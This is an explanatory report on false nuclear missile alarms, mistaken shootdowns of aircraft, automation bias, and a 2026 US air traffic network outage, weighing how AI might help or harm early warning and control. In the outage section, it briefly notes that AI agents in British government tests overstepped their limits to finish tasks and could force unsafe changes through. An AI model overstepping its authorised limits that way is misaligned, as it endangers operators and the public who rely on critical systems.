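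The Soviet Union could plan to wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack. It also had little choice, since it had no radars abroad to give it early warning. Its willingness to wait protected against a false alarm at least as much as Petrov's judgment did. Podvig warns that most of what is known about Soviet incidents comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Since 2020, Russia's written doctrine has allowed for nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, but Podvig suspects that the basic procedure is still to wait.

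Petrov's superiors first praised him, then questioned him repeatedly, and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. This treatment was unlikely to encourage the next duty officer to doubt the computer. There is less information about what engineers changed. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes satellites in two kinds of orbit, highly elliptical and geosynchronous. They view the missile fields from different angles, so a reflection that dazzles one is unlikely to reach the other at the same moment.

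### How far people deserve the credit

Brown insisted after the June alarms that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the error and the United States had never been close to launching anything. That is a fair reading, but people were less successful at preventing smaller steps, such as starting bomber engines or launching a command aircraft, which procedures required before they were sure the alarm was real. Although these steps are reversible, the other side may see them. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good.

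According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. It is also hard to infer much from these cases, because they all ended well and a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

The errors were also unusually easy to doubt. The chip generated reports of missiles that had landed without exploding, and the Soviet satellite reported an implausibly small attack. In his article on June 1980, Podvig asks the reader to imagine that the random numbers had instead been an assessment by a sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD would not have settled the matter if NORAD's staff did not understand how the AI had reached its conclusion. Podvig argues that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".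 Getto similarly argues that Petrov, who had one alarm to consider, might have struggled with dozens reported with high confidence.

### Why warning uses two kinds of sensor

In both American incidents, officers could check the alarm against data from infrared satellites and radars. Sunlit clouds can look like a rocket's exhaust to a satellite, but they do not return a radar echo that moves like a missile. Conversely, a warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 after picking up echoes from the moon, which has no exhaust for a satellite to detect.

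The second check takes time. Coastal radars pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. A land-based missile's half-hour flight leaves time for both checks, but a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast may leave almost none.

Having two sensors helps only if their data reach people separately. The fault in June 1980 was in equipment that prepared messages after NORAD had analysed the sensor data, so it could have produced a false attack warning however many sensors there were. SAC could recognise the error because it also received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars. The northern radars reported only to NORAD, so SAC could not check the 2,020 land-based missiles on its screen against direct radar data.

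### What an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much this separation matters. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any hour is 1 in 10 million. A satellite and a radar each give a false alarm in 1 hour out of 100,000, and neither ever misses an attack. Over 10 billion hours there would be 1,000 real attacks, and each sensor would give 100,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of real attacks divided by all the alarms of that kind, real and false.

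| What the staff see | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One alarm | 1,000 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 1,000 | 1 | About 99.9% |
| Two alarms, with one AI processing both feeds | 1,000 | 50,000 | About 2% |

An alarm from only one sensor is almost certainly false, even though the sensor is very accurate, because real attacks are much rarer than sensor errors. If the satellite's and radar's errors are independent, only 1 in 100,000 of the satellite's false alarms will happen in the same hour as a false alarm from the radar, so alarms from both in the same hour are almost certainly real.

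In the last row, one AI processes the data from both sensors and repeats half of the satellite's false alarms in its reading of the radar data. For instance, a satellite alarm might make it more likely to classify a faint radar echo as a missile. An officer would still see two sensors agreeing and might reasonably feel almost certain of an attack, but the second alarm would have raised the chance of one only from 1 to 2 per cent. Even if the AI repeated only 1 in 100 of the false alarms, there would be 1,000 false double alarms for 1,000 real attacks, so the chance of an attack after two alarms would be 50 per cent.

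The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000 per hour, there would be a 50 per cent chance that a single alarm was real. This is one reason to take Sagan's point about timing seriously.

### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

AI might make false alarms rarer. Shanahan notes that even experts who worry about AI in nuclear command think it could improve early warning, for example by detecting and tracking an adversary's systems more consistently. An AI could be trained on thousands of past examples, since nearly all of those 3,703 conferences followed a sensor's detection of a harmless physical event. It could calculate within seconds whether sunlight was likely to reflect into a satellite, or detect that four command posts were receiving different numbers. Fewer false alarms would also help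 people take a real one seriously. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead staff to ignore a genuine attack.

But accuracy does not make up for lost independence. Suppose the AI in the example cut each sensor's false alarms by nine tenths but still repeated half of the rest. There would be 5,000 false double alarms for 1,000 real attacks, so two alarms would mean a 17 per cent chance of a real attack. With the older, less accurate sensors, the chance was 99.9 per cent because they worked independently.

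The other reply is that there is no training data from real attacks. Singer made this objection to letting AI decide on a launch. It applies less strongly to warning, because missile tests show what a single launch looks like, and the satellites of 1980 already compared what they detected with their earlier observations of Soviet missiles. But nobody has recorded a nuclear attack by hundreds of missiles, and an enemy would have every reason to make one look unlike its tests.

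Developers would have to fill that gap with simulations. The false attack of November 1979 was a simulation designed to look real, and an AI trained on similar material might well have mistaken it for an actual attack. The missing data also make it hard to know whether reducing false alarms has made the AI more likely to dismiss a real attack. Developers can use each day's harmless detections to measure how often it raises a false alarm, but they have no record from which to measure how often it would dismiss a real attack. The objection is strongest against an AI that decides whether an attack is under way, and much weaker against software that flags a likely reflection and leaves the sensor's original alarm on the screen.

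### What commanders say

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A year later, the command's head described AI as already integral to its mission, in the remark about data analysis that Kimball criticised.

Shanahan, writing between these two statements, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems all but certain. All three statements could be true if the analysis takes place outside the formal nuclear system and feeds into it. This arrangement worries Shanahan because an error could pass through several AI models and reach leaders as a confident assessment. He warns that in a real crisis, leaders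 may not have time to ask how AI shaped that assessment. He wants them to know what part AI played in any recommendation they receive.

Cotton's emphasis on speed would make sense if officers used the time saved to check warnings. In November 1979 and September 1983, a few more minutes could have let people wait for data from another sensor. Faster analysis would have done little in June 1980, when NORAD had the right answer within minutes but the other command posts took half an hour to act on it. Neither commander's remarks make clear whether the same software will process satellite and radar data. The Pentagon is already looking for AI that combines several sources to track missile threats. Officers who use such a tool will need at least one feed that it has not processed.

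## Aircraft shot down by mistake and the part automation played

Officers dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 before anyone launched a missile. Crews defending ships, troops and cities against air attack have made similar errors and fired, and four of these mistakes killed 469 people between 1988 and 2020. Their weapons followed fixed rules and did not learn from data as present AI does, but the crews, much like the officer in the earlier radar example, had a doubtful track and about a minute to judge it. Investigators later found that the equipment had shown wrong information in some cases and that the crew had misread correct information in others.

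### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently stationed F-14 fighters there. Standing orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar to displays and weapons, tracked the aircraft accurately. But early in the flight, the sailor identifying aircraft received a single transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment was still pointed at the airfield and did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the code may have come from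 a military plane on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the aircraft was labeled as one in the system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

As the aircraft came closer, another sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The inquiry's medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The officer advising Captain Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him, which would also have shown a climb.

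The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. Rogers knew about it for roughly the last four minutes but was mostly watching the gunboats, and he had less than a minute for the final decision. He could have refused to fire, and had already held off once, although he had permission to engage at 20 miles. His adviser might have stopped the launch by correcting the reported altitude. Rogers gave the order to fire when the aircraft was nine miles away and not answering radio warnings. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

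Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. General George Crist, whose command ran the inquiry, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe did criticise the large screens for not showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which meant officers had to look back and forth between screens for vital information. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe had at first repeated the error after the incident, telling the public that the plane was diving.

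### Two Patriot losses, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise firing, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this partly to the computer's criteria, which were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, although the battery only needed to recognise those Iraq might use. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably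 because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning to the crew.

The Patriot crew believed the classification. They had about a minute to decide, and their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. In practice, only the crew could have stopped the launch. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. US Central Command found that the battery had followed its rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

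After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that units tried to provide one by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby. In April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and shot it down, killing the pilot.

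Once the launchers were ready, the officer could stop the engagement only by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement among the three crews offers little reassurance if they all relied on the same false track.

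According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two mistaken launches are about one for every 20,000 flights. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American units engaged only 11 targets in total, so almost a fifth of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. As in missile warning, even a very low error rate matters a great deal when real attacks are also rare.

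### Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces. Expecting a counterattack, it deployed short-range air defence units near Tehran's international airport but left the airspace over the city open. About four hours later, one of those units shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

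The crew had failed to realign the unit with north after moving it. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees. The airliner was to the southeast, at a bearing of 143 degrees, so the operator's screen showed it at 250 degrees, roughly in the direction of Iraq.

The operator mistook the aircraft for an attacker. He tried to report it to a coordination centre 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. He fired 20 seconds later, and again 30 seconds after that. Iranian procedure did not allow him to fire without an order from the centre, so he could have prevented the shootdown by following it.

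The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) puts more of the blame on the operator's superiors. Four airliners had taken off on similar paths since the move that Iran says caused the misalignment, and his command should have noticed that each would have appeared in the wrong place on his screen. It could also have told him about the flight, since Iran says its air defence network had cleared the plane to start its engines about 20 minutes earlier. Canada lost many citizens and was hardly neutral, and its investigators had no access to the unit's recorders, but they found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission.

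### Cases since 2024

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile and that the captain's decision to fire was wrong. Investigators blamed both problems with the identification equipment and the crew's poor grasp of the situation. Gettysburg, like Vincennes, used Aegis, and improvements to the system in the 36 years between the two incidents had not eliminated such mistakes.

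Three days later an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Preliminary findings indicate that a Russian Pantsir-S air defence system hit the plane as it approached Grozny, and that electronic warfare had disrupted its communications (Report, *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, 2026). Kazakhstan released an interim report in December 2025. In March 2026 its deputy prime minister said the commission had all its expert assessments and expected to present final conclusions within months (The Astana Times, *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*, 2026). None of these accounts explains what the Pantsir's operators saw or whether software influenced them, so the case is not yet evidence about automation.

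### How far automation bias explains the mistakes

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of automation bias, because the Patriot crew accepted the computer's wrong classification without confirmation from another source. Hawley argues that their trust had causes going back years. Tests had revealed that Patriot sometimes confused aircraft with missiles, but this warning was never included in operator training. It was reasonable for operators who had heard only that the system was reliable to trust it. The Army's investigators also criticised training built on "rote drills". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged exercises had already shown poor identification and recommended operating the system manually.

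The other cases fit less well. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the crews believed a false track, but the launch resulted from confusion about the system's mode. The operator in Tehran probably trusted a wrong direction on his screen. The misalignment should not have affected the displayed altitude or speed, which might have suggested an airliner climbing after take-off, but Iran has not explained how he judged the target.

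Several people on Vincennes trusted Aegis too little, believing a colleague even though the system had the correct altitude. Telling them to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped, and might have made things worse. However, once the aircraft had been labelled "F-14" because of the stray code, later doubts had little effect.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study published in 2024 by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examined more generally who trusts machines too much. It tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser was described as highly competent or still in testing. They also measured each participant's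 knowledge of AI and experience with it.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. How readily people changed their answers also depended on how hard the task was, how confident they were in their own judgment and how the adviser was described.

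If soldiers respond similarly, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course at all. Patriot's operators, who had learned the routines but not the system's weaknesses, may have been in that middle group. This is only a guess because the participants were members of the public who faced no danger and had no crewmates shouting at them. The experiment is better evidence that trust depends on knowledge than of how often a missile crew would be wrong.

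### When a person's approval is a safeguard

The shootdowns suggest that a person who must approve a launch is a safeguard only if that person has independent evidence, time to use it and real freedom to refuse. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and no wider picture of the airspace, and they had been trained to engage early. They were formally free to wait, but they believed a missile was about to hit them.

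Rogers also feared the consequences of holding fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark did not fire back. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. A captain could still choose not to fire under those rules, but he knew that his crew might die if he was wrong.

The three conditions only partly explain Vincennes. The ship also lacked somebody whose job was to check. Correct data was on a screen in front of Rogers's adviser and would have taken seconds to read, and Rogers had shown he was willing to wait. Crist noted that an inexperienced officer had taken over a post that would normally have provided a second check. Crowe wanted senior air defence officers to confirm or reject important reports, especially any that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

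People also have to understand what their approval will set off. In the F/A-18 case, the officer at battalion headquarters thought he was preparing for a decision that he had already made. In Tehran, the rules required approval, but the equipment let the operator fire without it. A lock that prevented firing until the command centre responded would have saved Flight 752. But it would also have left the unit unable to defend itself whenever communications failed, which is likely in a real attack.

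The US Air Force made a similar trade-off in 2003. After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission. There were no more mistaken launches, and luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

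The Soviet forces that shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 had far more time to decide. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, the Boeing 747 strayed hundreds of miles off its route and over Soviet territory. Investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, later concluded that its crew had not noticed that the autopilot was holding a constant heading instead of following the navigation system. The automation that played a part was therefore on the airliner. Soviet forces tracked the plane for more than two hours and assumed it was an American spy plane. A fighter pilot got close enough to see its lights, then shot it down on orders from the ground, killing all 269 people on board.

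The pilot, Gennady Osipovich, said years later that he had recognised the aircraft as a civilian type but had not told his controllers, who did not ask. He had time and independent evidence, but he thought the Soviet Union's enemies might use a civilian plane for spying. A human check can therefore fail even in good conditions if everybody has already settled on an explanation. Petrov had little independent evidence and was right. Time and independent evidence make a correct decision more likely but do not guarantee one. A list of shootdowns cannot show how much they help, because it leaves out the occasions when somebody held fire.

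### The case for better automatic identification

Some of these deaths are an argument for more automation. The British inquiry found that a working transponder reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Defense Science Board judged that the American identification system had "performed very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault seen in many exercises.

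The argument is even stronger for the airliners, which account for 466 of the 469 deaths. Flight 752's transponder and position broadcast were working, and civil controllers received both signals. The unit that fired may not have been able to read them, because Russian military equipment of that type can use a different frequency band from civil transponders. A receiver for the position broadcasts, connected to the operator's screen, could have shown him a passenger flight while he was looking for a cruise missile. On Vincennes, software that compared the spoken reports with the radar data could have warned Rogers that the aircraft was climbing.

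But a transponder reply is better for ruling out a threat than for proving one. A fault kept the Tornado from replying. An attacker could send a civilian code, as Crowe pointed out, so a crew cannot safely treat every such code as proof of innocence. Better equipment would not catch a false track like the one that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death unless it checked the track against another sensor.

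Software that objects to firing carries a different risk from software that recommends it. A crew that trusts the objections too much may let an attacker through, which can also kill many people. But near a busy airport, where nearly every aircraft is civilian, far more of the objections would be right than wrong. The Defense Science Board recommended both better identification and more control for operators. That seems right given these cases, since a person with a minute to decide needs better information more than anything else.

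### What the law protects

The loss of Flight 007 led governments to amend the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. In May 1984 ICAO's member states unanimously adopted Article 3 *bis*, which came into force in 1998. Under the article, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board if they intercept one. A state may still order a civil aircraft to land if it flies over the state's territory without permission. The article does not change states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including the right to defend themselves.

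Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, does not cover military aircraft such as the Tornado. It also sets no standard for how certain a crew must be before firing, so it does little to protect passengers when a crew mistakes their aircraft for a missile. It is mostly useful afterwards, for holding states responsible. In 2025 ICAO's governing council found that Russia had breached its obligations over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine have brought a complaint against Iran over Flight 752, but Iran disputes the council's power to hear it.

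Governments can also settle without a ruling. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability. Russia and Azerbaijan agreed on compensation for the Aktau crash in April 2026 (Petrova, 2026, *Russia and Azerbaijan Agree on Compensation for the AZAL Plane Crash*). Payment helps families, but engineers and commanders cannot learn from a settlement what to change.

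The convention's annexes on hazards and warnings may do more to prevent a shootdown, because they can keep airliners away from crews who might misidentify them. The Government of Canada found that Iran gave airlines no official warning before Flight 752 left, even though Iran had stopped using four air routes near the Iraqi border about an hour earlier. Closing the airspace around Tehran would have protected the passengers however badly the operator had set up his radar. A warning alone gives less protection. After the attack on the Stark, the United States warned that aircraft in the Gulf that did not identify themselves could be at risk from its ships, but few airlines changed their routes.

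## How far a failure in air traffic control spreads

Iran left the airspace over Tehran open on the night its forces shot down Flight 752. On 13 November 2026, the United States stopped departures nationwide because controllers could no longer rely on their radar and radios. Nobody died, although the router fault behind the ground stop affected both the main and backup lines.

### One router in Arkansas

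L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing a copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work included installing a router that lets older parts of the network exchange data with newer digital equipment. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician first tried to install the router on 21 October, failed, and suspended the work. The technician returned on 13 November and struggled again, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line made the connection too unstable for the router to configure itself properly. Bedford said the technician eventually "forced it through", according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

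This sent a flood of messages over the backup copper line and into the rest of the network. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern equipment should cope with that, but the routers that regulated the flow of radar and radio signals had been in place for about 25 years, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*. Signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 en route centres and several approach facilities.

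EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA first halted traffic in Chicago, then ordered the nationwide ground stop at 3:54. McCrory writes in *Air traffic radars and radio frequencies went down ‘simultaneously’* that controllers did not yet know what had failed or how widely. Departures resumed at 8:15, four hours and 21 minutes after the order.

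When one centre has a problem, the FAA normally hands its traffic to a neighbouring centre. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator quoted by WFTV, said this was impossible during the outage because the fault had affected the entire network. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris for taking too long to find the router. The network stabilised after the company isolated two sites, El Dorado and a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had done similar work about three weeks earlier (AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*).

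Counts of cancelled flights vary. The FAA's figure for that day was 12,462, including some cancelled for unrelated reasons. Lichtenberg gives more than 14,000 for Friday and Saturday together, and Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* gives more than 16,000, perhaps for a longer period. The order also disrupted flights already under way. *Flights halted at airports across US* (Funk, 2026) reports that by 5:50 p.m., 496 flights had returned to their departure airports and 104 had diverted elsewhere.

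The companies still disagree about the cause. Bedford blames the installation and configuration. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says the switch to fibre made worse. It has asked a router manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, told the Associated Press that it had received no such request and that its device had worked as the installer configured it. The request may have gone to Cisco, which made the older routers.

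The FAA's analysis is still preliminary, but its conclusion matters less for understanding how far a failure can spread than what Bedford called "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, as WSVN reported. Technicians had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble, so past installations gave little warning. Bedford said he was surprised that work at such a remote site could have such a broad effect. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, and presumably work at many of the other sites could have set off the same flood.

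### The search for an AI cause

People suspected AI within hours. Three days earlier, the FAA had extended SMART, its AI system for managing routes, to the airspace of all 22 centres. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a reporter officials were looking at it. The company that built SMART denied any connection, Duffy said it had played no role, and Bedford said on 14 November that he saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Two days later, Mullin told Fox News that he believed superintelligence was behind the week's failures at the FAA, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, repeating a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry.

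A more reasonable theory was that hurried software repairs had caused the outages. AI tools had found flaws in widely used software, and organisations were rushing to fix them. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quoted a newspaper report that attributed most of the outages to such repairs. There is good evidence for this in one case, which involved the NSA rather than the FAA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), the director of national intelligence said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after repairs to a common programming language.

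The December findings support neither theory, since the technician was routinely replacing copper with fibre, not repairing a security flaw. L3Harris disputes part of Bedford's account and would have benefited from an outside cause, but it also blames the routers. Their agreement on this is better evidence than the early denials, which officials made before anyone had examined the equipment.

Robert Mann, an airline analyst, doubted the official account for another reason. The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues* quotes him telling The New York Times it was "just not plausible" that a single router could take down a national network. Much of the sceptics' confidence that failures stay local rests on the same belief that one faulty part cannot disable a whole network, which was wrong in this case.

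An air gap would not have helped either. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* says the network has no connection to the internet, but the technician was authorized to work inside it. An AI agent with the same authorization could make the same mistake. Agents in the British government's tests overstepped their limits to finish a task, and an agent like that might also force a change through after repeated failures.

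### Faults that reach the backup

Bedford told Congress that the FAA's network "breaks every day" somewhere, usually without passengers noticing, because a second line takes over. This works when the problem that disables the first line doesn't affect the second. In the worst failures of recent years, the problem that disabled the main system was also present in the backup.

In January 2023 the FAA lost the system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways. The FAA stopped departures from 7:15 to 8:50 a.m., and airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and delayed nearly 10,000 (Droscher, 2026, *Today's FAA ground stop is only the 6th nationwide shutdown*). The FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files, after the outage had raised fears of a cyberattack (Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). The agency said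 at the time that the workers had been trying to synchronise the main database with its backup. Although a backup that constantly copies the original protects well against a broken disk, it protects poorly against mistakes because it copies them too.

Britain's failure on 28 August 2023 began with a valid flight plan for an airliner crossing British airspace from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two points with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy. Software at NATS, the company that controls British airspace, picked the wrong one when working out which part of the route lay over Britain. The resulting route made no sense, so the software shut itself down. The backup computer took over and processed the same plan with the same software, and both computers had shut down within about 20 seconds.

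The software had handled some 15 million flight plans before the one that caused the failure. Radar and radio kept working, but staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour, while the computer could process several hundred. Britain's aviation regulator later found that the failure had disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

A flight plan also overloaded ERAM, the en route computer at Los Angeles, on 30 April 2014. The plan was for a U-2, an American spy plane that cruises at about 60,000 feet, and it contained many turns but no usable altitude. The computer started checking the route for conflicts at every height from the ground up, ran out of memory and kept restarting. The FAA halted traffic around Los Angeles for roughly an hour. ERAM's two identical channels protect against a hardware fault in one of them, but a plan that overloads one channel will also overload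 the other.

Sometimes a primary line and its backup share a physical weakness. On 21 September 2026, a severed cable in New Jersey cut off both the primary and backup circuits of a radar facility, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). A separate backup can also fail. Controllers handling Newark traffic lost radar and radio for 90 seconds in April 2025, and an FAA official told Congress that the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do" (CBN News' *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus*). CBS News' *North Texas communications outage disrupts flights last week* describes a five-hour stop in Dallas after two cables were cut. The FAA blamed both L3Harris and the telephone company for the stop.

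In November 2026 the primary and backup lines belonged to the same network, and the flood spread beyond the line where it began. More lines of the same kind would not have helped much, but a link that used different equipment and did not accept the router's messages probably would have. Running the same AI on both the main system and its backup would recreate the British problem, since both copies would probably misread an unusual input in the same way.

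### Why nobody died

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA ordered the stop. Controllers had already arranged them to stay apart for some time without further instructions. At the altitudes where most airliners cruise, aircraft must be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles apart horizontally. Eastbound flights normally cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound flights at even thousands, so two jets that meet head-on should pass at least 1,000 feet apart even if no controller is watching.

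The vertical gap between aircraft matters because the horizontal gap disappears quickly. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. They close a five-mile gap in 5 ÷ 16 = 0.31 minutes, about 19 seconds.

| Head-on at 480 knots each | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One turn of a long-range radar | 12 seconds | 3.2 nautical miles |
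| The whole standard gap | 19 seconds | 5 nautical miles |
| Onboard collision instruction to meeting point | 35 seconds | 9.3 nautical miles |
| A blackout as long as Newark's | 90 seconds | 24 nautical miles |

Aircraft near an airport fly more slowly but closer together. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 250 knots each would close 12.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds, about four times the three miles that controllers usually keep between them. The FAA official who testified about Newark said he did not believe the blackout had significantly increased the danger. These figures are consistent with his view only if the aircraft were already on paths that did not cross.

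Controllers also train for the loss of radar. They go back to an older method: pilots report when they pass known points, and controllers estimate where each aircraft will be next. Because the estimates are rough, the gaps between aircraft have to be much larger, often ten minutes of flying time, and a centre can handle far fewer aircraft. If the radio fails as well, the pilot tries other frequencies and then, in cloud, continues along the last assigned route at a height set by fixed rules. The controller can therefore predict what the aircraft will do and keep others out of its way.

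During the ground stop of US flights on 13 November, pilots and controllers needed only some of their fallbacks. Some radars and frequencies kept working, and Duffy said there was never a "complete blackout", as Chokshi reports in *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*. Pilots and controllers also had text messages and satellite links, and a tower without a radio can signal with coloured lights. The FAA told pilots to use holding procedures set in advance.

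The last protection against a collision is a warning system on board airliners, called TCAS, that does not need controllers or ground radar. Like secondary radar, it gets the altitude of nearby aircraft from their transponders, and it times the replies to find their distance. It uses a series of replies to estimate how long two aircraft have before they meet. At cruising height, it alerts the pilots to the other aircraft when about 48 seconds remain, and at about 35 seconds it tells them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft communicate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

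Thirty-five seconds is enough time for two airliners to avoid a collision. If both crews take five seconds to react, and then one climbs and the other descends at 1,500 feet a minute, each aircraft moves 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, and they pass about 1,500 feet apart. The actual gap is a little smaller because an airliner takes a few seconds to start climbing or descending.

The ground stop kept more aircraft from joining the 3,500 already in the air, though it did not immediately make any of those safer. Halving the number of aircraft cuts the number of pairs that could collide to about a quarter, from about 6.1 million pairs among 3,500 aircraft to 1.5 million among 1,750. Most of those pairs are nowhere near each other, but the same ratio applies within one crowded sector, so a controller with half the traffic has roughly a quarter of the possible conflicts to watch for.

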